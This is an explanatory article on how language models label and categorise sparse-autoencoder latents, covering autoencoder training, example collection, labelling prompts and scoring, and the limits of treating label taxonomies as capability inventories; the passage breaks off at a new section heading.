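# Labelling and Categorising Sparse-Autoencoder Latents with Language Models, and How Reliable the Resulting Capability Taxonomies Are

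## What are sparse-autoencoder latents, and why do language models label them?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into separate units called latents. A latent is zero on most text and positive on some. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to errors in computer code. An autoencoder's latents together form its dictionary, and dictionaries for current models commonly hold from 16,000 to many millions of latents.

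There are too many latents for people to read through, so since 2023 researchers have had language models write a short description of each one, called its label. Some have gone on to sort the labelled latents into categories such as "code", "reasoning" or "safety". The categories and the rule that assigns latents to them make up a taxonomy. Treating a taxonomy as an inventory of what the studied model can do relies on a chain of inferences, any of which can fail.

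### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which depends on the token and the text before it. ("Activation" on its own means the single number that a latent outputs on one token.) Templeton and colleagues took their vectors from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and adds to.

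*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron, the obvious unit to inspect, as one of the intermediate values inside a layer's feed-forward block. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the small one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One author scored a sample of neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which, on a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even form a guess about what the neuron responded to. These scores come from one annotator and one tiny model, and later work has questioned whether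 neurons are as hard to interpret as the scores suggest.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in the space of activation vectors and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other. If two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.1, the first feature at strength 1 also registers as the second at strength 0.1. This interference does little harm as long as most features are absent most of the time.

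*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, it stored more of them, at angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

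### How the autoencoder works

If features are directions, one can try to find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the task as finding a set of directions such that a sum of just a few of them reconstructs each activation vector. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that solves it approximately, with little compute. Each training example is normally the activation vector of a single token (*Latent Terms*, 2026).

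The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into one number per latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant $c$:

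$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active latent, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Templeton and colleagues include the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

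This produces zeros because activating a latent lowers the loss only if it explains enough of $x$ to outweigh the penalty. If a latent's direction has length 1 and the other latents are held fixed, the part of the loss that depends on its activation $f$ is $(p-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $p$ is the amount of $x$ along that direction that the others leave unexplained. This is smallest at $f = p - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $p$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore also makes every active latent's activation too low by $\lambda/2$.

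*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed the defect by dropping the sparsity penalty. Its TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Google's open dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models use JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that describes them, uses "latent" for a unit of the autoencoder and "feature" for something the language model itself represents, though earlier papers used the words interchangeably. The distinction is useful because a latent need not match any feature.

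These dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they studied most closely. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. These totals somewhat overstate the number of working latents, because 65% of those in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this share to 7%.

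A dictionary doesn't capture everything in the vectors it was built from. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its vectors. When Gao and colleagues fed their reconstructions back into GPT-4 in place of the real vectors, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. No latent represents the information lost in reconstruction, so that information is never labelled or categorised.

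Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity but does not directly reward recovering any particular structure in the model. Training produces a numbered list of directions with no meanings attached, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

### Why language models do the labelling

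People label latents fairly well, but slowly. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement above any automatic measure they had, but their annotator covered only 162 latents and neurons. At five minutes per latent, one person would need about eight months to label a dictionary of 16,000 latents and some 1,400 working years to label one of 34 million. Researchers also usually have more than one dictionary to label. Google's second release, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, covers every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

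Automated labelling predates sizeable dictionaries for language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron fired and describe what they had in common. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the accuracy of the predictions determined the description's score. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and only a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Polysemantic neurons were one suspected reason, since a short phrase can hardly describe a neuron that fires on both citations and Korean text.

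Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would produce units that a short phrase might describe. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the same procedure to latents, using Anthropic's Claude as the explainer (the model that writes the label). Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and got the same result.

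The remaining obstacle was cost, which fell quickly. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released an open pipeline and estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. The paper that followed, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), put the price of writing a million labels at $200.

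Most people who look up a latent today use Neuronpedia, a free public database of model internals. It began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons and for a while ran a game in which visitors wrote the descriptions. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), players submitted over 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million descriptions, far more than volunteers could have written.

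Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has since cooled. Google's team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on them, though it still expected the dictionaries to be useful to others. A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't use a dictionary. One adapted copy of the model turns an activation vector into a passage of English, and another turns the passage back into a vector (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Labelled latents are still widely used, and the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders.

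### From texts to a claim about ability

It is easy to slide from "this latent fires on proofs" to "this model can do mathematics" without noticing the steps between. An invented latent makes them visible. Suppose that it fires strongly on the word "therefore" in mathematical proofs and weakly on "therefore" in other writing, such as court judgments. On proofs that do without the word it stays at zero. Four different things might then appear in a study of this latent:

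1. **The texts it fires on.** Its top-activating examples, the passages from some chosen corpus on which its activation is highest, are all extracts from proofs.
2. **Its label.** The explainer reads those extracts and writes "mathematical reasoning".
3. **Its category.** An annotator, which may be a person or another language model, files it under "reasoning".
4. **A capability claim.** Someone reads the taxonomy and concludes that the model can reason mathematically.

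Only the activating texts are observed, and they depend on the corpus searched. The label generalises from them by predicting that the latent will fire on new mathematical reasoning and on little else. These examples cannot show whether the latent responds to mathematical reasoning or to the word "therefore", because every one contains both. A proof written with "so" and "hence" instead would distinguish the two. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and reserve their top grade for labels tested against counterexamples and near misses.

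Some real latents are similar to the invented one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose, and in one of their larger dictionaries more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the" in various contexts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives "therefore" itself as an example of a surface cue, and does not count a latent as a genuine reasoning feature if such phrases activate it in text that contains no reasoning.

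*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) illustrates how much a latent can depend on wording. The researchers took latents that detected backtracking, where a line of reasoning doubles back, and tested them on passages that still backtracked but had the verbal cues removed. Latents from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5% of these passages. A dictionary trained on longer chunks of text detected 66%, so the failure does not extend to every sparse autoencoder.

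Assigning a label to a category adds no new evidence about the latent. An annotator who sees only the label "mathematical reasoning" will reasonably choose "reasoning", and any mistake in the label becomes harder to spot because the category gives even less information about the original texts. Even a better label, such as "the word 'therefore' in proofs", could go under mathematics, logic or grammar, depending on how the categories are defined.

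The largest leap is from a label to a claim about capability. Even if the label had been right and the latent did respond to every kind of mathematical reasoning, that would show only that the model's internal state differs between text that contains such reasoning and text that does not, which doesn't establish that the model can produce sound proofs. In a simpler example from OpenAI, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and a description of the texts it fires on does not show which. Templeton and colleagues gave the same warning about their safety-related latents, noting that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

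Forcing a latent on can show how it affects the model's behaviour, which a list of top-activating examples cannot. The same group found a latent that fires on the name of a computer function when the function adds numbers, but not when it multiplies them. When they forced this latent on during code that involved no addition, the model responded as if the code were meant to add numbers.

The lack of a latent for something also doesn't show that the model doesn't know it, so a dictionary isn't a complete inventory of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

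## How are a latent's top-activating documents collected?

To collect the texts that a latent fires on, researchers choose a corpus, run the model over it once, and decide which passages to keep and how to display them. Several of these decisions can change what the latent appears to respond to.

### Running the model over a corpus

It is natural to search a corpus that resembles the autoencoder's training text, since latents form around what that text contained. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large open text collection. They cut the text into passages of 256 tokens, ran the model over each passage and recorded which latents fired on which tokens, and how strongly. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of how labelling procedures affect label scores, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) searched only 320,000 tokens from each corpus, in 10,000 sequences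 of 32 tokens.

Researchers don't store every activation, because nearly all of them are zero. A dictionary of 131,000 latents produces about 1.3 trillion activations over 10 million tokens. In the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 latents were active on a typical token, so the non-zero activations came to under 600 million.

Researchers often discard the first position of each passage, which holds a special token marking the start of the text. Paulo and colleagues did so for Google's Gemma models because they had heard that the dictionaries were not trained on that position. Delisle and Tan (2026) give a more general reason in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Language models produce a few enormous values at certain positions, and in Meta's Llama models these are mainly at the start. Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that fire almost exclusively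 there. Such a latent's top-activating examples would be the openings of arbitrary passages, and an explainer asked for their common theme might well invent one. Dropping the first position doesn't fix every model, though. It cut the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

In a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never fired in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues searched, and 30% fired no more than 200 times, although the average latent fired several thousand times. These shares depend heavily on the text searched and the length of the passages. Only 5% of latents never fired when the passages were 1,024 tokens long, the length used in training. With text from the Pile, another open collection and a closer match to the training data, the figure was 1% even for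 short passages. A latent that looks dead in one search may therefore fire on other text. In a dictionary an eighth of the size, only about 10% of latents fired fewer than 200 times, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more latents specific to its training data.

The corpus determines which latents can be labelled. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 latents from a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found at least one activating example for 258 of them in the Pile but for only 215 in Wikipedia. For a larger model, Apertus-8B, requiring ten examples removed 51% of the latents that had fired at least once. A taxonomy built under this rule leaves out latents that rarely fire, which are probably also the most specialised.

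Ten examples also cover a much larger share of a rarely firing latent's activations than of a frequently firing one's. The top ten include most of the activations of a latent that fired 12 times, but only the highest 0.01% for one that fired 100,000 times.

### Scoring whole documents

To rank whole documents or passages, researchers need a rule for combining the token activations within each one. The three invented documents in the table show how much the ranking depends on that rule. Tokens not listed in the table have zero activation.

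| Document | Length | Active tokens | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 tokens | 1 token at 9 | **9** | 9 | 0.09 |
| B | 100 tokens | 40 tokens at 2 | 2 | **80** | 0.8 |
| C | 20 tokens | 10 tokens at 3 | 3 | 30 | **1.5** |

A ranks first by maximum, B by sum, and C by mean. The sum favours long documents, while the mean favours short, dense ones. If all passages have the same length, the sum and the mean produce the same ranking, because the mean is the sum divided by a constant. For a corpus cut into pieces of equal length, the only choice is therefore between the maximum and the sum.

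Published pipelines usually score a document on each latent by the highest activation that any of its tokens reaches. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this score, and Van der Ben and colleagues similarly count a latent as active on a corpus if its maximum there exceeds a threshold. The maximum shows whether a property appears strongly anywhere in a document, because unrelated text can't dilute it. It also identifies a particular token, which helps if the next step is to cut out a short extract.

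Ranking documents by their peak activation lets a single odd token put a document at the top of the list, as in A. A text that mentions dogs once can score as high as one that discusses them throughout. Longer documents also have more tokens and so more chances of a high peak, which is another reason to use passages of equal length.

A less common rule scores a document by the latent's activation on the last token alone. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses it to pick training examples for language models, on the grounds that the model has access to the whole text only at the last position. This rule produced slightly better models than averaging did, with combined benchmark scores of 4.18 and 3.68, against 2.77 for random selection. The difference is small and comes from a different task, so it doesn't settle which rule is best for labelling. In labelling, the last-token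 rule would give A, B and C a score of zero unless the latent fired on their final word.

Duplicated documents cause problems under any of these rules. Exact copies of a passage get the same score, so they sit side by side in the ranking. Web text contains many repeated licence notices, cookie warnings and syndicated articles. If one such notice appears ten times and activates a latent strongly, the latent's top ten examples are all that notice, and the explainer has no evidence of which part of the notice matters. Removing near-identical passages before ranking solves most of this problem. The checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose for publishing label scores includes the corpus's name, size and domain and the method of selecting examples, but has no entry for duplicates.

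### The strongest examples or a spread

Once the passages are ranked, the simplest method is to keep the top few. Van der Ben and colleagues gave the explainer the ten strongest passages for each latent. This practice is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. When OpenAI gave a neuron description a high score in 2023, the score meant that the description accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

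Other studies sample more widely. Jiang and colleagues used ten activating phrases chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 examples from across the range of activations, and compared three ways of choosing them: taking the strongest, sampling at random, and taking a fixed number from each decile of activation strength.

A latent's strongest examples can misrepresent where it usually fires. Suppose the invented "therefore" latent, strong in proofs and weak elsewhere, fired 4,000 times in the corpus, 200 times in proofs and 3,800 times in court judgments, essays and other writing. Its 40 strongest examples would all be proofs, while a random 40 would contain about two proofs and 38 passages of other writing. Taking four examples from each decile would produce about the same mix as the random sample, because every decile holds the same number of firings, but it would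 be less likely to miss the strong ones. This may be why Paulo and colleagues got very similar results from random and decile sampling.

They also describe a real latent of this kind. Its strongest examples were all about buffers, whether physical barriers, chemical solutions or computer memory. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A label based only on the strongest examples would describe the concept of a buffer, but the latent seems to respond at least partly to the letters "buff".

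Weak activations can mislead too. Another latent's strongest examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, but when given a sample from the whole range, the explainer produced a description of prepositions, articles and words of quantity. Some weak activations may just be interference between features. It is therefore reasonable to rely on the strongest examples when the question is what a latent represents at full strength. But a taxonomy is usually meant to describe what thousands of latents respond to in ordinary text, so its examples should include ordinary activations as well, even if this muddles some labels.

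### Cropping and marking

Explainers rarely see whole documents. Paulo and colleagues cut each example to 32 tokens, with the active tokens anywhere inside the window. They expected this to fail for latents that depend on longer stretches of text, but longer windows would have meant either fewer examples or a more expensive explainer. In a 32-token window, for instance, a latent that fires at the end of a long argument might look like a latent for full stops.

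The active tokens then need marking, because a latent can fire on just one word of a sentence. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around these tokens and listed their activation strengths underneath. In a sample entry from their prompt, the brackets enclose "over the moon", whose three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a finer marking scheme when it has a language model judge whether a latent responds to only one thing. One kind of bracket marks the span with the highest activation, another marks further tokens above a threshold, and unmarked text is context. The instructions require the marked spans themselves to share a meaning or function, not just appear in sentences on similar topics. Under that rule, a judge looking at the "therefore" latent would have to notice that the marked word never changes. However, both cropping and marking can leave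 cues that help a scorer for the wrong reasons.

### Choosing negative examples

Activating examples show which properties a latent's texts share, and negative examples, on which the latent stays at zero, can show which of those properties matter. Most pipelines draw negative examples at random. Jiang and colleagues gave the explainer ten random non-activating phrases alongside the ten activating ones. Van der Ben and colleagues kept negatives out of the explainer's prompt and used ten random ones to test the finished label. EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline used twenty, also for testing.

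Random negatives are simple to collect, but they are usually too easy to distinguish from activating passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is likely to have nothing to do with the latent's subject. Refuting the label "mathematical reasoning" for the "therefore" latent requires a proof on which the latent does not activate. If one passage in 200 came from such a proof, ten random negatives would include one only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the wrong label would perfectly separate the activating passages from the negatives, because every negative would be about something other than mathematics.

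The alternative is to use negatives that resemble the activating texts. To find them, Paulo and colleagues suggest taking texts that activate a neighbouring latent, one whose decoder direction is close to the target's, but don't activate the target itself. These texts are likely to be similar to the activating ones. They cite earlier findings that many labels are too vague to distinguish a latent from its close neighbours, a problem that random negatives would hardly ever reveal.

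Including texts or images with low activations doesn't automatically help. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoders for images, had GPT-5.6 Terra predict which image would activate a latent more strongly. It concludes that showing low-activation images next to high-activation ones cannot directly separate confounded properties. For example, if every strongly activating picture shows a bird on a branch, a low-activation picture of a car doesn't show which of the two the latent responds to, but a picture of an empty branch would.

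### The interpretability illusion

Even when examples are carefully chosen from one corpus, examples from another may suggest a different interpretation. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2021 on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron in each of several corpora and looked for a pattern in each list. A neuron's list from one corpus often suggested a single, simple concept, while its list from another suggested a different concept that was equally convincing on its own. They called this an interpretability illusion, because the neuron was encoding something far more complex than either list implied. They found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons.

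They traced the illusion to two causes. First, common text collections cover only narrow slices of the English sentences that could be written, so a neuron that responds to several kinds of sentence will look simple in a collection that contains only one of them. Second, sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together in BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. A reader will then find a theme in the top sentences whether or not the direction as a whole has one. They recommended testing any proposed meaning on several datasets.

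The finding about combinations of neurons matters for sparse autoencoders because a latent's direction is a combination of neurons or of residual-stream coordinates. But training selects these directions for sparse activity, which might make them less prone to the illusion than arbitrary directions. Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the BERT experiment on latents, and the closest evidence is mixed.

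Van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same latents separately from the Pile, filtered web text, Wikipedia and computer code. The scores of individual labels shifted considerably between corpora, but automatic measures rated the labels as similar in meaning. If the illusion were as strong as in BERT, the labels should have diverged. The measures may have been too coarse to detect the difference, since they would probably rate "buffers" and "words containing 'buff'" as similar. Paulo and colleagues also found that the corpus made little difference. Their labels reached a median of 0.74 on one test with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile, where guessing gives about 0.5. But those medians describe the dictionary as a whole, and would look the same even if individual latents had received quite different labels from the two corpora.

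There is better evidence that a tidy list of examples can mislead about a single latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated texts that resembled their activating examples. Eight latents whose labels scored above 0.9 did not fire on any of the new texts. Three of these failures may be due to the generated texts, which began abruptly with the words meant to activate the latent. In the other five cases, the original examples presumably shared something that the new texts lacked. This result is milder than the BERT one because it shows that the apparent meaning was incomplete, not that a second corpus would have suggested a different meaning.

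### Labels without records

Many researchers skip all of this and look latents up in a public store. They then depend on whatever examples the store has kept, which is sometimes nothing. Swift and Psounis ranked the latents of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary by how strongly and steadily they fired on two collections of training data for chat models, and the same four latents came top on both. When they looked these up on Neuronpedia, they found this:

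| Latent | Label | Recorded activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1198 | possessive 's | none |
| 480 | numbers after quotes | available, but a poor fit |
| 329 | none | none |
| 1067 | quotation marks followed by numbers | none |

In its examples, latent 480 fired on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which only loosely matches its label. Latents 1198 and 1067 had no text to check their labels against. Four latents are weak evidence about the store as a whole, but these four mattered most for the purpose at hand. Anyone with enough computing power can collect the missing examples again, because the model and the dictionary are both public. However, the new examples might come from a different corpus than the one used for the original label, so a mismatch would not prove that the label was wrong when it was written.

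The labels missing from a store may not be random either. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and found stored labels for 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. They suggest that the other 4,015 may be missing because Goodfire had removed many latents related to harmful content. If so, anyone sorting the remaining labels into categories would undercount the safety-related latents and couldn't tell from the labels alone.

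## How does a language model turn the examples into a label?

The explainer receives a prompt containing the collected examples and instructions, and it replies with a phrase or a sentence. It has no access to the latent itself. The wording of the instructions and the choice of examples affect what it writes.

### Inside a labelling prompt

Paulo and colleagues begin their prompt by asking the explainer to act as a meticulous researcher looking for patterns in language. They then explain the angle brackets and the activation values. They tell the explainer to describe what the examples have in common, keep the description short and ignore unhelpful examples. It should summarise patterns instead of listing marked words, and it must not list several possible interpretations. The last line of its reply must start with a fixed tag so that a program can find the label.

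The prompt then gives a few worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are idioms such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the prompt gives "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" as the right answer. The example has three short sentences, none containing an idiom with negative sentiment, so it can't show whether the latent needs positive sentiment. An explainer that imitates this answer will tend to include any property the examples happen to share. The prompt then lists 40 passages for the latent being labelled, and the explainer writes its label.

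The ban on alternative interpretations means that even a polysemantic latent gets a single description. The rule about summarising discourages literal labels, even when one would fit. In the invented example, the marked word in every passage is "therefore", but an explainer that has to find a broader pattern may well write "mathematical reasoning".

Some prompts also include negative examples. For the "therefore" latent, one would expect labels something like these:

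| Evidence in the prompt | Expected label |
|---|---|
| The strongest examples, all from proofs | mathematical reasoning |
| The same, plus random negative examples | mathematical reasoning |
| The same, plus proofs without "therefore" as negative examples | the word "therefore" in mathematical proofs |
| Examples of all strengths, plus those proofs | the word "therefore", most strongly in proofs |

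Suppose a latent activates on the word "therefore", and its strongest activating examples all come from mathematical proofs. A language model shown only those examples might label the latent "mathematical proofs". Proofs without "therefore", where the latent is inactive, rule out that label, but random negative examples don't. The model could still choose "'therefore' in mathematical proofs", which is too narrow. Negative examples can't broaden a label, so the model also needs weaker activating examples, which show the latent activating on "therefore" outside mathematics.

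Another optional extra is a list of the tokens that the latent promotes, meaning those it makes the model more likely to output next. To get the list, researchers multiply the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s = W_U\, d_i$$

The highest-scoring tokens go into the prompt. The calculation leaves out anything that later layers do with the latent, so it shows only the direct effect.

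EleutherAI describes a latent whose label changed because of this list. The latent fired on function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer, Llama 3 70B, found no pattern in the words before them. The promoted tokens were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants, and when the explainer reached them in the prompt, it revised its label to mention female pronouns.

The top tokens can also serve as a label on their own, without an explainer. This way of naming latents takes the least compute, and it is a useful baseline for judging whether a more elaborate method is worth the extra compute. The label can list either the tokens the latent promotes or the tokens on which it fires. Listing the tokens on which it fires works well for latents that fire on the same tokens regardless of context. EleutherAI looked for these in GPT-2 by selecting latents whose top activations fell on 20 or fewer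 different tokens. It then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent still fired. A substantial share of the latents in early layers still fired.

Naming the invented latent "therefore" would take almost no work and would be more accurate than "mathematical reasoning". Naming a latent after its tokens works less well when the activating words vary. Paulo and colleagues show a latent that fires on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and their explainer's label refers to a return or reversal. People given only a list of tokens would have to work out that theme themselves.

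### What improves a label

Paulo and colleagues changed one part of their set-up at a time and scored the resulting labels on more than 500 latents from Gemma 2 9B. The scores come from two tests in which a scorer uses the label to pick out activating passages (detection) or correctly marked tokens (fuzzing). The table gives medians:

| Set-up | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 40 examples with activation values, Llama 3.1 70B as explainer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
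| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person as explainer (100 latents) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Few of these choices make much difference. Changing the length of the passages had no significant effect, and the largest loss, 0.06 on fuzzing, came from switching to a much smaller explainer. The middle half of the latents in the standard set-up had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86, so a label's score depends far more on the latent than on the prompt.

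The person's labels scored no higher than those of the two larger models, which suggests that a better explainer alone wouldn't raise these two scores much. The models date from 2024, though, and newer ones may do better. On a more demanding test, where the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, the person's labels scored higher, at 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's.

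Asking the explainer to reason step by step produced no clear gain and made labelling much slower. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, explainers given extra information or reasoning steps tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

Sampling has a small effect on average but large effects on individual latents. For the latent that fires on "buffer" and "Buffy", using examples from the whole range of activations raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For the food latent, the same sampling lowered fuzzing from 0.89 to 0.57 and detection from 0.89 to 0.54. A pipeline could generate both labels for every latent and keep the better one, using about twice the compute.

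The advantage of broad sampling also depends on the test. These tests draw their activating passages equally from every decile of activation strength, which favours labels written from a similar mix. On a third test, which uses a text-embedding model to measure how similar a label is to each passage, labels written from the strongest examples scored highest, at 0.70 against 0.66 for random sampling.

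Labels are cheap enough that cost need not decide most of these questions. In July 2024, EleutherAI's average request was about 960 tokens long and the average reply about 30. At the prices of the time, a million labels cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues give a figure of $200 per million latents, or 0.02 cents each. Claude's labels scored about the same as Llama 70B's, so they had little reason to pay more.

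### Labelling a latent by its effects

EleutherAI also found that adding promoted tokens to the prompt didn't raise scores overall. But it tested how well labels predicted which texts activate a latent, so a label got no credit for correctly describing the latent's effect on the model's output.

Some latents are hard to describe except by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B output words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. The label based on those texts scored only 0.6 on detection. To label latents by their effects, they forced each one on at the end of ten prompts and showed the explainer which next tokens became more likely. Latents with poor labels from activating texts tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe.

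*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels based on activating texts with two kinds of label based on the latent's effect on output. VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens that the latent promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, according to the matrix multiplication described above. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random passages, with and without the latent forced to a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effects of later layers.

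They put each label through two tests:

- **Inputs.** A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the first five have the higher average activation.
- **Outputs.** The studied model writes text with the latent forced on, and again with each of two random latents forced on instead. The label passes if a judge can match it to the right set of texts, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

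Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the evidence worked best overall. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once helped, as did joining the finished labels together, but asking a language model to merge the labels into one smooth description made them worse.

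The output-based labels sometimes also described inputs nearly as well as the usual method's labels did. For latents from Gemma 2's residual stream, VocabProj and TokenChange together came within 3.5 points of the usual method on the input test, without searching a corpus. However, that test is lenient. The label "mathematical reasoning" would probably pass for the "therefore" latent, because the neutral sentences leave the latent at zero, so it only needs to fire on one proof containing the word.

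Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the labels for 100 latents where both the usual label and the output-based VocabProj label had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the VocabProj label was more general, and in the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. In one example, a latent fires on competitive business and financial text and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Someone categorising this latent might choose economics or conflict, depending on which label they had.

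Output-based methods can even label latents that never fired in the search. The researchers took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that were classed as dead in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from their output-based labels and tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents, but only 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are very unlike ordinary text, so it remains unclear how often these latents fire in normal use.

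A method that relies on the vocabulary poorly describes latents that have no natural expression in words, such as those that track a token's position in the text. VocabProj also describes effects less well in early layers, where much of the model's computation is still to come.

### Several labels for one latent

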